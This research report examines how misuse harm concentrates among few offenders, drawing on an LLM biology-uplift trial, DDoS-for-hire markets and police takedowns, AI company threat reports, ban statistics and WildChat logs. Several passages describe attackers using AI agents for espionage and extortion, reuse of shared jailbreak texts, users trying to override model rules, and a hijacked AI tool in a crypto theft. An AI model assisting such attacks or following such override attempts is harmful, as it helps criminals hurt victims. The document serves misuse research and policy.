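The AI scenario depends on a ten-point rise in laboratory success, which researchers can test with harmless materials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Righetti was one of the trial's senior authors. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks representing parts of the work of making a virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with safety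 filters off, while the rest had only the internet.

Only 4 of 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The biggest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but even that difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

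People with AI tended to get further before failing. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people with AI than without it got that far. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing the results, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit seems more likely than none.

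The trial showed no sign of the ten-point rise in Righetti's scenario, but it was too small to rule one out. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because there were so few successes, the data are compatible with AI having multiplied the success rate for the core tasks by as much as 2.62, from 6.6% to about 17%.

The results also don't show what share of novices could make a weapon. The organisers supplied an equipped laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately, without having to combine them into one project. But they had only eight weeks of four-hour sessions, and a determined person might keep trying for a year.

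AI helped much more with computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology problems. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The AI models often did better on their own than the novices using them, so many novices were not getting the best out of the models.

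One explanation for the gap between the two studies is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill people acquire by doing something rather than reading about it. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show people what to do with their hands.

But bad advice was also a problem. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) examined the trial participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often been wrong, and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to current systems. Better advice will not necessarily produce better laboratory work, but it removes one reason the novices failed.

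### Whether a clean record means safety

No amateur biologist is known to have carried out a mass attack. If such attacks were easy and many people wanted to commit them, some would probably have happened by now. But the lack of known attacks doesn't prove that amateurs are harmless or that biology is too hard for them, and it isn't enough to tell whether the risk is low or very low.

Suppose that 10,000 hobbyists had each worked for 15 years, or 150,000 person-years in total, and none had attacked anyone. By the usual statistical standard, that record would rule out only rates above about 20 attacks per million person-years. Righetti's highest rate, the one for biology PhDs, is more than 60 times lower, so the hobbyists would probably have a clean record even if their true rate were ten times that. The number of hobbyists is invented, but the conclusion does not depend much on it.

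The same is true of epidemics caused by lone attackers in general. If the yearly chance of one is 0.15%, the chance of a decade without one is 98.5%. If AI raises the yearly chance to 1.05%, the chance of a decade without one is still 90%. Ten years without such an epidemic would therefore be only weak evidence that AI had not raised the risk.

The record may also be missing cases. Health investigators first blamed the Oregon outbreak on restaurant workers, and it was identified as an attack about a year later, after the commune's leader accused former aides. A smaller attack might have passed for ordinary food poisoning. Failed attempts are even easier to miss. Righetti found about eight public ricin incidents in the United States this century, but some of the specialists he interviewed believed that more than ten people a year intended to use ricin.

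The difficulty of past biological attacks does not guarantee that future ones will be difficult. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a weak protection, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. They base this on their own years in laboratories rather than on a test. Hong and colleagues' trial partly supports them, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, many more than the researchers had expected. But 94% of all participants failed to complete the core tasks, which supports the opposing view.

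### Whether one attack could outweigh all the others

A single future biological attack could still do more harm than all past attacks combined. An epidemic that barely met Righetti's definition would kill 10,000 people, more than 500 times the 19 deaths that Tin and colleagues counted over 31 years. If the 1977 influenza epidemic began with an accident, it suggests that one release can reach millions of people.

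Righetti's baseline of 2,000 expected deaths a year is over 3,000 times the recorded average of about 0.6, and even the bottom of his range is more than 200 times that average. But these estimates are only valid if the model's structure is sound, and they depend on judgements about how many people would try to attack and whether a virus they could make would spread. Experts in a larger survey that Righetti used fell into two camps on whether it would spread. Someone who thinks no lone attacker could succeed would reject even the lower end of his range.

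If the model is roughly right, a handful of people account for nearly all the expected harm from deliberate misuse of biology by individuals. They would be hard to find in advance, because each might attack only once. At present they would most likely be trained biologists, like the person the FBI believed sent the anthrax letters. In Righetti's AI scenario, however, people without a biology doctorate carry out about four-fifths of the expected attacks.

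## Attacks for hire on websites: who buys them and what reduced them

Services that sell attacks on websites keep logs of who attacked what, and hackers have leaked many of these logs, whereas people who attack with pathogens leave almost no records to study. Researchers have also measured how the number of website attacks changed after police acted, which hardly anyone has done for the other tools.

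A *distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack* floods a website or an internet connection with so much traffic that ordinary users can't get through. Services known as "booters" or "stressers" launch these attacks for anyone who pays a fee, often a few dollars a month. Customers mostly use them to disconnect opponents from online games.

Customers need no technical skill. They open a website, pay, type in the victim's internet address and choose how long the attack should last. In the most common type of attack, the service sends requests to badly configured computers around the world and forges the victim's address as the sender. Those computers send their replies to the victim, and the replies can be hundreds of times larger than the requests.

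Booter operators describe their services as stress tests, and a company may lawfully flood its own server to see how much traffic it can take. But *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that booters are used overwhelmingly for illegal purposes, such as teenagers disrupting online exams at their schools. Closing a booter therefore does very little harm to innocent people, unlike closing an image generator.

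### Attacks per customer

In *Stress Testing the Booters*, Karami, Park and McCoy (2016) examined leaked databases from two booters, Asylum Stresser and Lizard Stresser. For a third, which they call VDO, they checked the public list of users and attacks every ten minutes for eight weeks.

| | Asylum Stresser | Lizard Stresser | VDO | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 18 months | 2 weeks | 8 weeks | |
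| Registered users | 26,075 | 12,935 | 11,975 | 50,985 |
| Paying subscribers | 3,963 | 176 | 2,779 | 6,918 |
| Attacks | 483,373 | 15,998 | 138,010 | 637,381 |
| Attacks per subscriber | 122 | 91 | 50 | 92 |
| Targets | 142,473 | 3,907 | 38,539 | 184,919 |

The three services took in about $91,500, or 14 cents per attack. Most victims were home internet connections and gaming servers, but a few were government, media and police websites. Attacks from VDO lasted 27 minutes on average.

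These totals give an average of 92 attacks per subscriber, but we can't tell from them whether everyone attacked often or a few people attacked constantly.

*Inside Booters*, by Santanna, Durban and colleagues, analysed 15 leaked databases. Only 6% of customers had launched just one attack. Half had launched 17 or fewer, a quarter more than 50, and one person had launched 2,308 in about eight days.

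They don't report what share of attacks the most active users made, but a minimum can be calculated from their figures. In the ten databases that show how many users launched attacks, 935 people made 68,257 attacks, an average of 73 each. If half of them made at most 17 attacks and another quarter made at most 50, the less active three-quarters averaged no more than 28, so they made at most 29% of the attacks and the busiest quarter made at least 71%. For ordinary crime, the busiest quarter of offenders account for about 60% of offences. The comparison is rough because the 17 and 50 come from the overall distribution, which may not cover exactly the same people as the ten databases.

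Login records from one of the services, booter.tw, provide a separate check. Of the 289 users with recorded logins, 60 had logged in from three or more countries. Those 60 made 28,362 of 48,829 attacks (58%), so the 60 busiest users, about a fifth of the total, must have made at least 58%. Nearly all of the site's users had launched attacks, so this is a share among offenders. It matches or exceeds the 58% of ordinary crime that the top fifth of offenders account for.

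All these databases have gaps. Operators deleted records, and some seem to have copied part of their data from other booters. Santanna and colleagues advise caution in using the data.

### Many attacks for one small payment

Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021) interviewed nine booter operators for *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*. The interviews suggested instead that the market depends on large numbers of young customers who buy a few attacks and then stop, rather than on a small group of big spenders.

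Both accounts can be right, because customers buy a period of access and can attack as often as they like during it. In the leaked databases, over half of the customers had paid $5 or less, and few had paid twice. The money comes from many customers who each spend little, even though a minority of them launch most of the attacks. Someone who pays $5 and attacks 17 times in a weekend may still be a casual user who would not have paid $50.

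Counting attacks also exaggerates how many people a heavy user harms, because one customer can attack the same rival many times in an evening to keep them off a game. About 70% of attacks lasted less than ten minutes, partly because longer ones cost more, and customers repeated 58% of attacks within five minutes of their ending.

Most users did little to hide their identity. Vu and colleagues found that when police redirected seized booter sites to a warning page, only 2.3% of visits came through known proxies, which conceal a visitor's address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. The heaviest users may be more careful. On booter.tw, people who logged in from three or more countries, probably through such tools, averaged 473 attacks each, compared with 82 for those who logged in from one country. If so, a warning sent to every address in a seized database would be more likely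 to reach a casual user than a heavy one.

### What happened when customers couldn't use PayPal

Asylum Stresser and VDO accepted PayPal at least some of the time, and 15% and 23% of their registered users, respectively, bought a subscription. Lizard Stresser accepted only Bitcoin, and fewer than 2% of its registered users subscribed. At Asylum's rate, Lizard Stresser would have had nearly 2,000 subscribers instead of 176.

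Karami and colleagues attribute only part of the gap to Bitcoin. Lizard Stresser's owners had just attacked the PlayStation and Xbox networks at Christmas, and the publicity may have led many people to sign up out of curiosity. The service also offered no free trials. Its records cover only its first two weeks, so some users may have subscribed later.

But having to pay in Bitcoin clearly stopped some people from subscribing. Of 225 messages to customer support, 42 were about paying by PayPal, and one would-be customer wrote that he wanted "to buy this ASAP but I don’t have bitcoins". If all 42 had subscribed, the subscription rate would have risen only from 1.4% to 1.7%, though most people who give up on a purchase never write to complain.

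Those who did pay in Bitcoin averaged 91 attacks in two weeks, while VDO's subscribers averaged 50 in eight weeks. The awkward payment method may have put off casual buyers and left the keener ones. But the comparison is weak evidence for this, because the services differed in other ways and many VDO subscribers probably had access for only part of the eight weeks.

Karami and colleagues also tested a payment barrier. For about six weeks in spring 2014 they tracked booters' PayPal accounts, then began reporting them to PayPal, which investigated and froze them. They analysed the 23 services that had reliably been able to take PayPal payments.

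- The average PayPal account lasted about eight days before the intervention and three to four days after it.
- The share of services able to take PayPal payments on a given day fell from 70–80% to about 50% within two days, and later varied between 10% and 30%.
- Seven of the 23 services closed, and most of the others turned to alternatives such as Bitcoin.

This shows that the intervention hurt sellers. The researchers couldn't count how many buyers gave up or how many attacks they would have launched. Many sellers kept opening new PayPal accounts even after losing the money in their old ones, and the researchers infer from this that sellers had lost customers. If Bitcoin had worked just as well, sellers would have had no reason to take that risk. The argument is convincing, but the monitoring ended in late July, so it can't show whether the effect lasted. Vu and colleagues cite later research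 in which PayPal significantly reduced booters' revenue by closing their accounts.

### Arrests, takedowns and warnings

Researchers count attacks by running decoy computers that look like the badly configured machines booters exploit. The decoys record each attempt to use them, including the victim's address, without passing on the traffic. Collier and colleagues used these records from June 2016 to January 2019 to test whether attacks fell below the number expected from the trend and the season. Vu and colleagues later used two sets of decoys, figures from a network security company, and the totals that booters advertise on their websites.

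In the table, the last two rows come from Vu and colleagues and the others from Collier and colleagues.

| Measure | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Three campaigns with 38 arrests in total | No significant change | |
| Four arrests and closure of Webstresser, a leading booter | −25% | Two weeks |
| Closure of the booter section on Hackforums, a hacking forum, in 2016 | −28% | Prolonged |
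| FBI seizure of 15 domains, with three arrests, December 2018 | −39% | About two months |
| Search adverts in the UK, December 2017 to June 2018 | Growth in UK attacks stopped | While the adverts ran |
| Seizure of 49 domains, December 2022 | −20 to −40% | About six weeks |
| Seizure of 13 domains, May 2023 | No significant change | |

Arrests did little to reduce attacks because customers could easily switch to another service and operators in other countries felt safe. Webstresser had 151,000 registered users and had launched over 4 million attacks, according to Verdict, yet its closure reduced attacks for only two weeks. During that time, attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had made the arrests, rose by 144%, probably in protest.

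Closing many sites at once worked better, partly because the industry depends on few people. Collier and colleagues estimate that about 50 booters are active at a time and that only the top ten launch significant numbers of attacks. Many of the rest resell attacks from the larger ones. One operator said that 70% of his capacity came from other sites. Running the servers is tedious, and several of the people who did it quit after the 2018 seizures because the risk no longer seemed worth it.

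### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

In December 2022 police in several countries took 48 booters offline, about half of those operating. Vu and colleagues found that 25 came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours, and that the other 23 never returned. In May 2023 police seized the sites of 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, after a median of two days.

Operators, like customers, vary in determination. The first seizures seem to have driven out the less committed ones, some of whom advertised their software for sale or looked for programming jobs. Those who had already rebuilt once were ready to do it again.

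The replacement sites appeared quickly, and most had nearly the same names as the old ones, but they had 80–90% fewer visits. About three-quarters of the 653,000 internet addresses that connected to the seized sites connected to only one of them. Some of those visitors may have gone to a booter that police hadn't seized, but many may have given up.

Attacks fell much less than visits did, and recovered within about six weeks. One possible reason is that casual customers left while heavy users found another service. If the busiest quarter of customers make at least 71% of attacks, losing all the others would cut customers by 75% but attacks by at most 29%. Attacks may also have fallen less than visits because the two largest booters, which advertised over half of all attacks, survived both rounds of seizures, and because new small services opened.

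The fall of 20–40% is probably also an overestimate of the seizures' effect. Attacks often dip around Christmas, and in 2021, when there was no takedown, they fell significantly in two of the four datasets. But in 2022 they fell significantly in all four, so the seizures very likely had some effect.

British police also set up fake booters that showed a warning to anyone who registered. The sites had about 7,000 visits in two months, and traffic dropped off within about a week of its peak. They were mainly meant to make customers wonder whether the next booter they tried belonged to the police. On Hackforums, the belief that these services were legal or that police ignored them was much less common than five years earlier.

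### Warnings in search results

The cheapest measure was search advertising, which cost a few thousand pounds. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) paid Google to show people aged 16 to 24 in the UK a notice that booting was illegal when they searched for attack-for-hire services. Attacks on the UK had been rising steadily but levelled off during the six months of adverts, while attacks on the United States kept rising.

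Collier and colleagues think the adverts mainly stopped people from becoming customers, because existing customers already had a booter and little reason to search for one. That would explain why attacks levelled off rather than fell. People could scroll past a notice in a second, so anyone it stopped was a casual user.

The adverts were not assigned to countries at random, so something else may have slowed attacks in Britain. The decoys also record where the victims are, which is only a guide to where the attackers live, though a reasonable one for gamers because online games usually match players in the same country. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts ended, which makes coincidence less likely but also means that police would have to keep paying for adverts. Vu and colleagues report that similar adverts in other European countries had mixed short-term results.

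### The April 2026 operation

Police have since combined these methods. In April 2026 authorities in 21 countries sent more than 75,000 emails and letters warning suspected users to stop, according to CyberScoop's *Officials seize 53 DDoS-for-hire domains in ongoing crackdown*. They also arrested four people, seized 53 domains, had more than 100 web addresses removed from search results and created search adverts aimed at young people. FastNetMon's *Europol-backed Operation PowerOFF targets DDoS-for-hire ecosystem, contacts 75,000+ users* (2026) reports that they had earlier run separate operations against "high-value users". Investigating the heaviest users and warning the rest makes sense if some customers launch far more attacks than others, as the leaked databases suggest.

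The warnings reached only a small part of the market. The seized databases held over 3 million accounts, so there was one warning for every 40. That total overstates the number of attackers, because many accounts belong to people who only looked around or who had several accounts. In the ten leaked databases, about 15% of registered users had launched an attack. At that rate, 450,000 of the 3 million accounts would have been used for an attack, six times the number of warnings.

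These databases could also show how concentrated the attacks are among users. Santanna has published a method for analysing such records, including the number of attacks per user, according to Curated Intelligence's *Analyzing DDoS-as-a-Service customer databases*. Applying it to 3 million accounts would give a far better estimate than data on a few hundred users of booter.tw.

It's too early to tell how much the April operation achieved. *'Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control'* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the security company Link11 counted 42% fewer attacks on European organisations in the first half of 2026, but that the strongest attacks set new records. More than half of that period came before the operation. The pattern would fit a market that is losing casual customers while the more capable attackers stay, but one company's figures can't establish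 that.

Large booters also remained in business. In September 2026 the US Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, which had already lost a domain in 2022. Security experts estimated that it had more than 550,000 users, and its prices ranged from €25 to €19,999 (Greig, 2026, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*). Someone who pays the top price is clearly determined and probably wouldn't be put off by a warning in a search result.

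### Whether the results apply to more serious harms

Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* argues that it would be a win if booters changed from casual tools for teenagers into niche services for committed criminals. That seems right for attacks like these, because there would be fewer of them and police could concentrate on the people who remained. The same change would be much less reassuring for a tool that one committed criminal could use to kill thousands.

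Warnings reduced attacks partly because many young customers believed that booting was legal or that nobody cared. Someone trying to cause an epidemic has no such misunderstanding to correct, because they already know it is a crime. Temporary measures are also more useful against frequent minor harms. Six weeks with 30% fewer attacks spares many people an interrupted game or exam, even if the attacks then resume. Delaying a single catastrophic attack by six weeks would help only if police used the time to find the attacker.

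The attack counts are also a poor measure of severity. A gamer's lost connection and a day-long government outage each count as one attack, so an intervention could cut the total by a third without preventing any of the worst cases. FBI agents told Collier and colleagues that booters lead young people into more serious crime. If so, a warning might prevent graver harm years later. That is plausible, but none of these studies followed the customers to find out.

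Undressing apps are the closest parallel to these attack services, since they are also cheap, need no skill and appeal to people acting on impulse. The PayPal results suggest that cutting the apps off from ordinary payments would close some of them and deter many buyers, at least for a while, though it would not affect free tools. Even a brief reduction could matter more with these apps, because a fake nude can keep circulating long after it is made, while a gamer can usually reconnect once an attack ends.

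## Who misuses AI models

An AI company that runs its own model can record every request, so it could learn far more about the people who misuse the model than the leaked booter logs showed about website attackers. But as of December 2026, no AI company is known to have published how harm is distributed among its users. Outsiders must rely on three kinds of evidence, none of which was collected for this purpose.

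| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Company threat reports | What certain offenders did, and how AI helped them | How common such offenders are |
| Counts of bans and child-safety reports | How often a company acted | How many people it acted against, and how much harm they did |
| Public chat logs | What people asked for | What they did with the answers |

Goldstein and Sastry separate three questions about any misuse of AI: whether a system could do it, how well it does it, and whether people actually use it that way. Hong and colleagues studied the second question in a laboratory trial, and this section presents evidence on the third.

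### The offenders in threat reports

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also consists of selected cases, mostly scams and covert political campaigns. The table therefore shows what kinds of offenders there are, but not how common each kind is. Several offenders used *agents*, AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own.

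| Offender | What they did | What AI added |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state spies (Anthropic) | Targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Agents ran much of the operation and rebuilt tools that security software had detected |
| A user linked to Chinese police (OpenAI) | Tried to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister | Little: the model refused, and the campaign seems to have gone ahead without it |
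| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft group (Anthropic) | Stole companies' data and demanded payment | In one theft, agents did nearly all of the work |
| Romance scammers in Cambodia (OpenAI) | Probably defrauded hundreds of people a month | Translation, messages and a chatbot that made the first contact |
| One French-speaking activist (Anthropic) | Attacked European political parties and media, and took about 140,000 records | Agents did work that used to need several specialists |
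| Ordinary users | No cases | Unknown |

The last row is empty because of how the companies choose cases. A teenager who asks a chatbot for a cruel message about a classmate wouldn't appear in a threat report, even if a million others did the same. The reports also leave out anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. The user with links to Chinese police described operations with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models. OpenAI learned of these only because the user asked ChatGPT to edit status reports about them.

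Attackers are also not always easy to classify. Anthropic traced one espionage operation against about 50 organisations to a group of Chinese speakers that included two undergraduates. It warns that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it.

The two companies give different impressions of how much AI matters, mainly because they describe different crimes. OpenAI found that AI-written content didn't seem to decide whether a campaign succeeded. Some posts from a single batch got tens of thousands of views and others almost none, probably because some of the accounts that posted them were much more popular. The Cambodian scammers seem to have found many of their victims through paid adverts. Anthropic argues that AI has replaced labour, so that individuals can run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Both could be right, because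 a scammer still has to reach people and win their trust, whereas someone breaking into a computer doesn't need an audience.

Neither company could compare its offenders with similar people who had no AI, so these are judgements rather than measurements.

Google's reports suggest that serious attackers' use of AI changed quickly. In November 2025, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described attackers who had gone beyond using AI to save time and were deploying new kinds of AI-enabled malware. The May 2026 edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), described attackers using AI on an "industrial" scale. That month Google also announced the first attack tool it believed someone had developed with AI to exploit a previously unknown software flaw, and said it may have prevented a large attack. By September Google was warning that AI gave attackers with few resources the reach of a state,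 according to Townsend's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026). In November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described a shift to autonomous attacks.

We can't tell from that trend what share of all harm these attackers cause. Companies also have some reason to emphasise impressive cases, since those advertise what their models can do and how well they catch criminals.

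### Risk scores for 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) comes closest to ranking users by harm. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gives each a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combines up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could help, and up to 30 for actual or potential damage.

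The average score was 46.8. Only one offender, a suspected state-sponsored espionage group, reportedly scored 100. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

A user's technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of their score was only 0.28, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of different techniques a user employed was no better a guide. The riskiest users stood out because they used AI inside networks they had already broken into, while most of the others used it to prepare. About two-thirds of the accounts asked for help with malicious software, but only 54 (6.5%), with an average score of 56.4 points, used AI to spread from one computer to others in a victim's network.

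Guru and colleagues add that the highest-risk users were not always the most active, so a company that looked only at its busiest accounts could miss some of the most dangerous ones.

The scores can't show whether a few users caused most of the harm, because no account can score more than 100. The average score is 46.8, so the top tenth of accounts can hold at most about 21% of the points, however much damage they did. Damage has no such limit, since one intruder may steal nothing and another a billion dollars. Most of the points also measure the user and the model rather than the damage.

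### Bans and child-safety reports

The 832 accounts in the study are a tiny, carefully chosen part of Anthropic's bans. Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic (2026) report about 2.1 million bans during 2025, or roughly 2,600 for every account in the study. A later update reports 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Anthropic's figures | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
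|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 690,000 | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,000 | 1,700 | 42,000 |

It's very unlikely that harmful use grew eightfold in six months. Anthropic also bans people for breaking its terms of service or for using its products from countries it doesn't serve, and it doesn't publish how many bans each reason accounts for. One person who keeps opening new accounts can receive many bans. Some bans were also mistakes. About 11% of appeals succeeded in early 2026, compared with about 3% in 2025, although few banned users appealed.

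Anthropic doesn't publish its number of users alongside its bans, so we can't tell what share of users it banned. For OpenAI, we can roughly compare reports with users. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists the reports it sends to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American organisation that passes them on to police. It sent 126,597 in the first half of 2026, up from 75,027 a year earlier. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, which would mean about one report for every 6,300 users over six months.

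The share of users reported must be lower than that, because OpenAI may file several reports about one person or one image. The share who tried something similar without OpenAI noticing could be much higher.

Of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic made in the first half of 2026, 84% came from matching files against known abuse images. Most of the people involved may well be dangerous, but they had probably uploaded existing images rather than used the AI model to create them.

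A company could publish much more useful figures without naming anyone, such as the share of confirmed victims harmed by the most active 1% and 10% of offenders. It would have to link accounts, weight harms by severity and, which is harder, find out what happened after a conversation ended. OpenAI's estimates of what scammers earned, for instance, come mostly from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT.

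### Requests in public chat logs

The best public evidence on individual users is old. For *WILDCHAT*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered people free use of ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024 if they let the researchers publish their conversations. Users didn't need an account, so the researchers counted internet addresses instead of people. They recorded about a million conversations from 204,736 addresses, or roughly five per address.

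At least one of two automatic filters flagged 10.46% of users' messages as toxic. Of the messages that one of the filters flagged, it classed 88.5% as sexual. Many of those were probably requests for erotic fiction, which need not harm anyone. The users were also unusual because they had accepted that strangers would read their chats, which gave anyone planning a crime good reason to stay away. The service was free and didn't require an account, so people who wanted erotica had good reason to use it.

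Many unsafe requests reused text that other people had posted online, so a few writers supplied text to many users. Zhao and colleagues counted 9,845 uses of the seven most common texts. At most 1,297 people, or 0.6% of all users, made these requests, averaging at least 7.6 each. The number of people is a maximum because some may have used more than one of the texts.

Only 211 users made 3,903 of the uses, all with a single text, so the busiest 211 copiers must have made at least 40% of all the uses. They were at least 16% of the copiers. Under the formula fitted earlier, the top 16% of ordinary offenders commit about half of all crime, and the busiest copiers' true share of uses could easily be that high or higher. But a copier who tries the same text twenty times in an evening hasn't necessarily harmed twenty people.

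Zhao and colleagues released the internet addresses in a scrambled form that still lets researchers link conversations from the same address. They could therefore estimate how all the flagged requests, not just those that used copied text, were spread across users. The estimate would be rough because addresses change and several people can share one.

In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) studied how people treat the chatbot itself. They analysed 777,453 English conversations from 2023, mostly from a site where people compare models. After correcting for false alarms, they estimated that 0.90% of users' messages insulted, threatened or otherwise mistreated the model. Of the messages flagged by their word-based filter and a standard content filter, 37.4% exactly repeated an earlier one. These are shares of messages, so they don't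 show how many people were responsible.

Insulting a chatbot doesn't hurt another person, but the findings on timing are relevant to misuse. Attempts to override a model's rules were most common in the first message, while insults and threats built up during a conversation. Users who tried to override the rules seem to have arrived with a plan, and those who became abusive look more like Cornish and Clarke's provoked offenders.

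Zeng and colleagues also found that models differed mainly in the users they attracted. The share of first messages that a filter flagged as harassment or hate varied about 36-fold between models, from 0.20% to 7.03%. After the model had replied, the rate varied only about sevenfold. Models with fewer restrictions seem to attract people who want forbidden material from the start. If a company tightens its rules, misuse of its model may therefore fall partly because those people have switched to another one.

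### The Binance theft and everyday fraud

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers it calls TraderTraitor, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). The FBI had also blamed them for taking about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. The same people seem to be responsible for the largest thefts here, which isn't always the case when a few events account for most of the harm.

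People disagree about how much AI contributed to the theft. According to a November 2026 report by Futurism, Binance's investigation found that the hackers had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal pointed out that the tool belonged to Binance and argued that nothing else in the theft required AI. If he is right, the theft shows that a company's own AI can be a weak point, but it is poor evidence that AI made the thieves more capable. The group had already stolen $1.5 billion, so it was plainly skilled and determined.

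In 2024 Americans sent the FTC about 2.6 million fraud reports, 38% of which involved a loss. Losses totaled $12.5 billion, with a median of $497. It would take more than 12 million losses of that size to match the Binance theft. The average loss was about 25 times the median, so even in everyday fraud a minority of victims accounted for most of the money. The FTC's totals don't show how much of this fraud involved AI, and they exclude the many cases that victims never report.

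A small number of independent offenders can defraud many people. The Cambodian romance scammers may have been taking in thousands of dollars a day, according to their own messages, which OpenAI couldn't verify. If each such network took in $5,000 a day, about 3,450 of them would need a year to steal as much as the Binance thieves did, but each would defraud thousands of people in that time.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian network, whose users kept records of workers' debts and fines and discussed apparent detention and escape attempts. Some workers may have been trafficking victims whom the bosses forced to commit fraud. Such workers type the scam messages but are neither casual users nor determined actors. An on-screen warning wouldn't stop a worker who can't leave, and banning one account would hardly affect the person in charge.

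### How AI could change the four quantities

AI could increase each of the four quantities that make up total harm.

| Quantity | How AI could raise it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| People with the means | AI supplies skills they lack | Individuals ran campaigns that used to need a team, according to Anthropic |
| Prevalence | Each act takes less effort, so more people act on an impulse | The surge of sexual images on Grok |
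| Frequency | Agents repeat an act with little further effort | One extortionist, or perhaps a small group, attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, according to Anthropic |
| Severity | Attackers get further and take more | Risk scores rose among the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, but these measure potential as well as actual damage |

Because the four quantities multiply, total harm would grow about fivefold if AI raised each of them by half. The evidence is uneven, because the Grok surge involved millions of images while the evidence on the other three quantities comes from a few hundred accounts that Anthropic selected.

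Agents matter most for how concentrated harm is, because they could let people do more harm without being more determined. Suppose 1,000 casual users each send one abusive message to a stranger. The top 1% of them send 1% of the messages. If ten of those users instead each have an agent message 200 strangers, the total rises to 2,990 messages, and the top 1% of users are responsible for 67% of them.

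In a company's records, those ten would look like the prolific uploaders on MrDeepFakes, but each made only one decision. Suppose the company adds a small barrier that stops nine in ten casual users. If the ten are casual too, one remains and the number of messages falls by 90%. If they are determined and get past the barrier, the number of messages falls by only 30%. The concentration is the same in both cases, so the company can't use it to predict which result it will get.

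Agents increase concentration only if some people use them much more than others. If all 1,000 users had an agent contact 200 people instead of one, they would send 200,000 messages and do 200 times as much harm, but the top 1% of users would still be responsible for 1% of the messages.

### Whether agents have made casual users prolific

There is good evidence that agents have made determined people more prolific. The extortionist who attacked about 30 AI companies found one approach that worked and repeated it with slight changes. The French-speaking activist ran a campaign for a month using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Of the accounts Guru and colleagues studied, 80% had misused Claude Code, a programming tool that can work as an agent, so agents were already the usual method.

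No published case clearly shows the same thing happening to a casual user. Guru and colleagues found more people with low or moderate skill carrying out live attacks in the second half of their study, which suggests AI is replacing skill. The finding doesn't show that those people were less determined than earlier attackers.

The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that casual users haven't harmed people with agents. Someone who idly set an agent to harass 200 strangers would probably not be notable enough for a threat report, and would appear only as one of the 11.4 million bans.

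Attacking each victim clearly takes less effort than it used to. Anthropic describes thieves who gave an AI system a general goal and left the details to it, often without understanding the computers they were breaking into. But many of the offenders in its report first did a lot of work, such as finding stolen keys or building software to manage their agents. That work probably still deters most casual users, but it may not for long, because Anthropic reports that anyone can now download software that does much of it. A few programmers would then do the hard part for many users, as the makers of undressing apps already do.

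## Which AI access controls stop which users

An AI company can put obstacles in front of people before they misuse its model, and others can still limit the damage afterwards. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this sequence the Misuse Chain and divide it into three stages:

1. Someone acquires the means to do harm. These usually include an AI model and something else, such as chemicals or convincing social media accounts. Companies and governments can limit what models do and who may use them.
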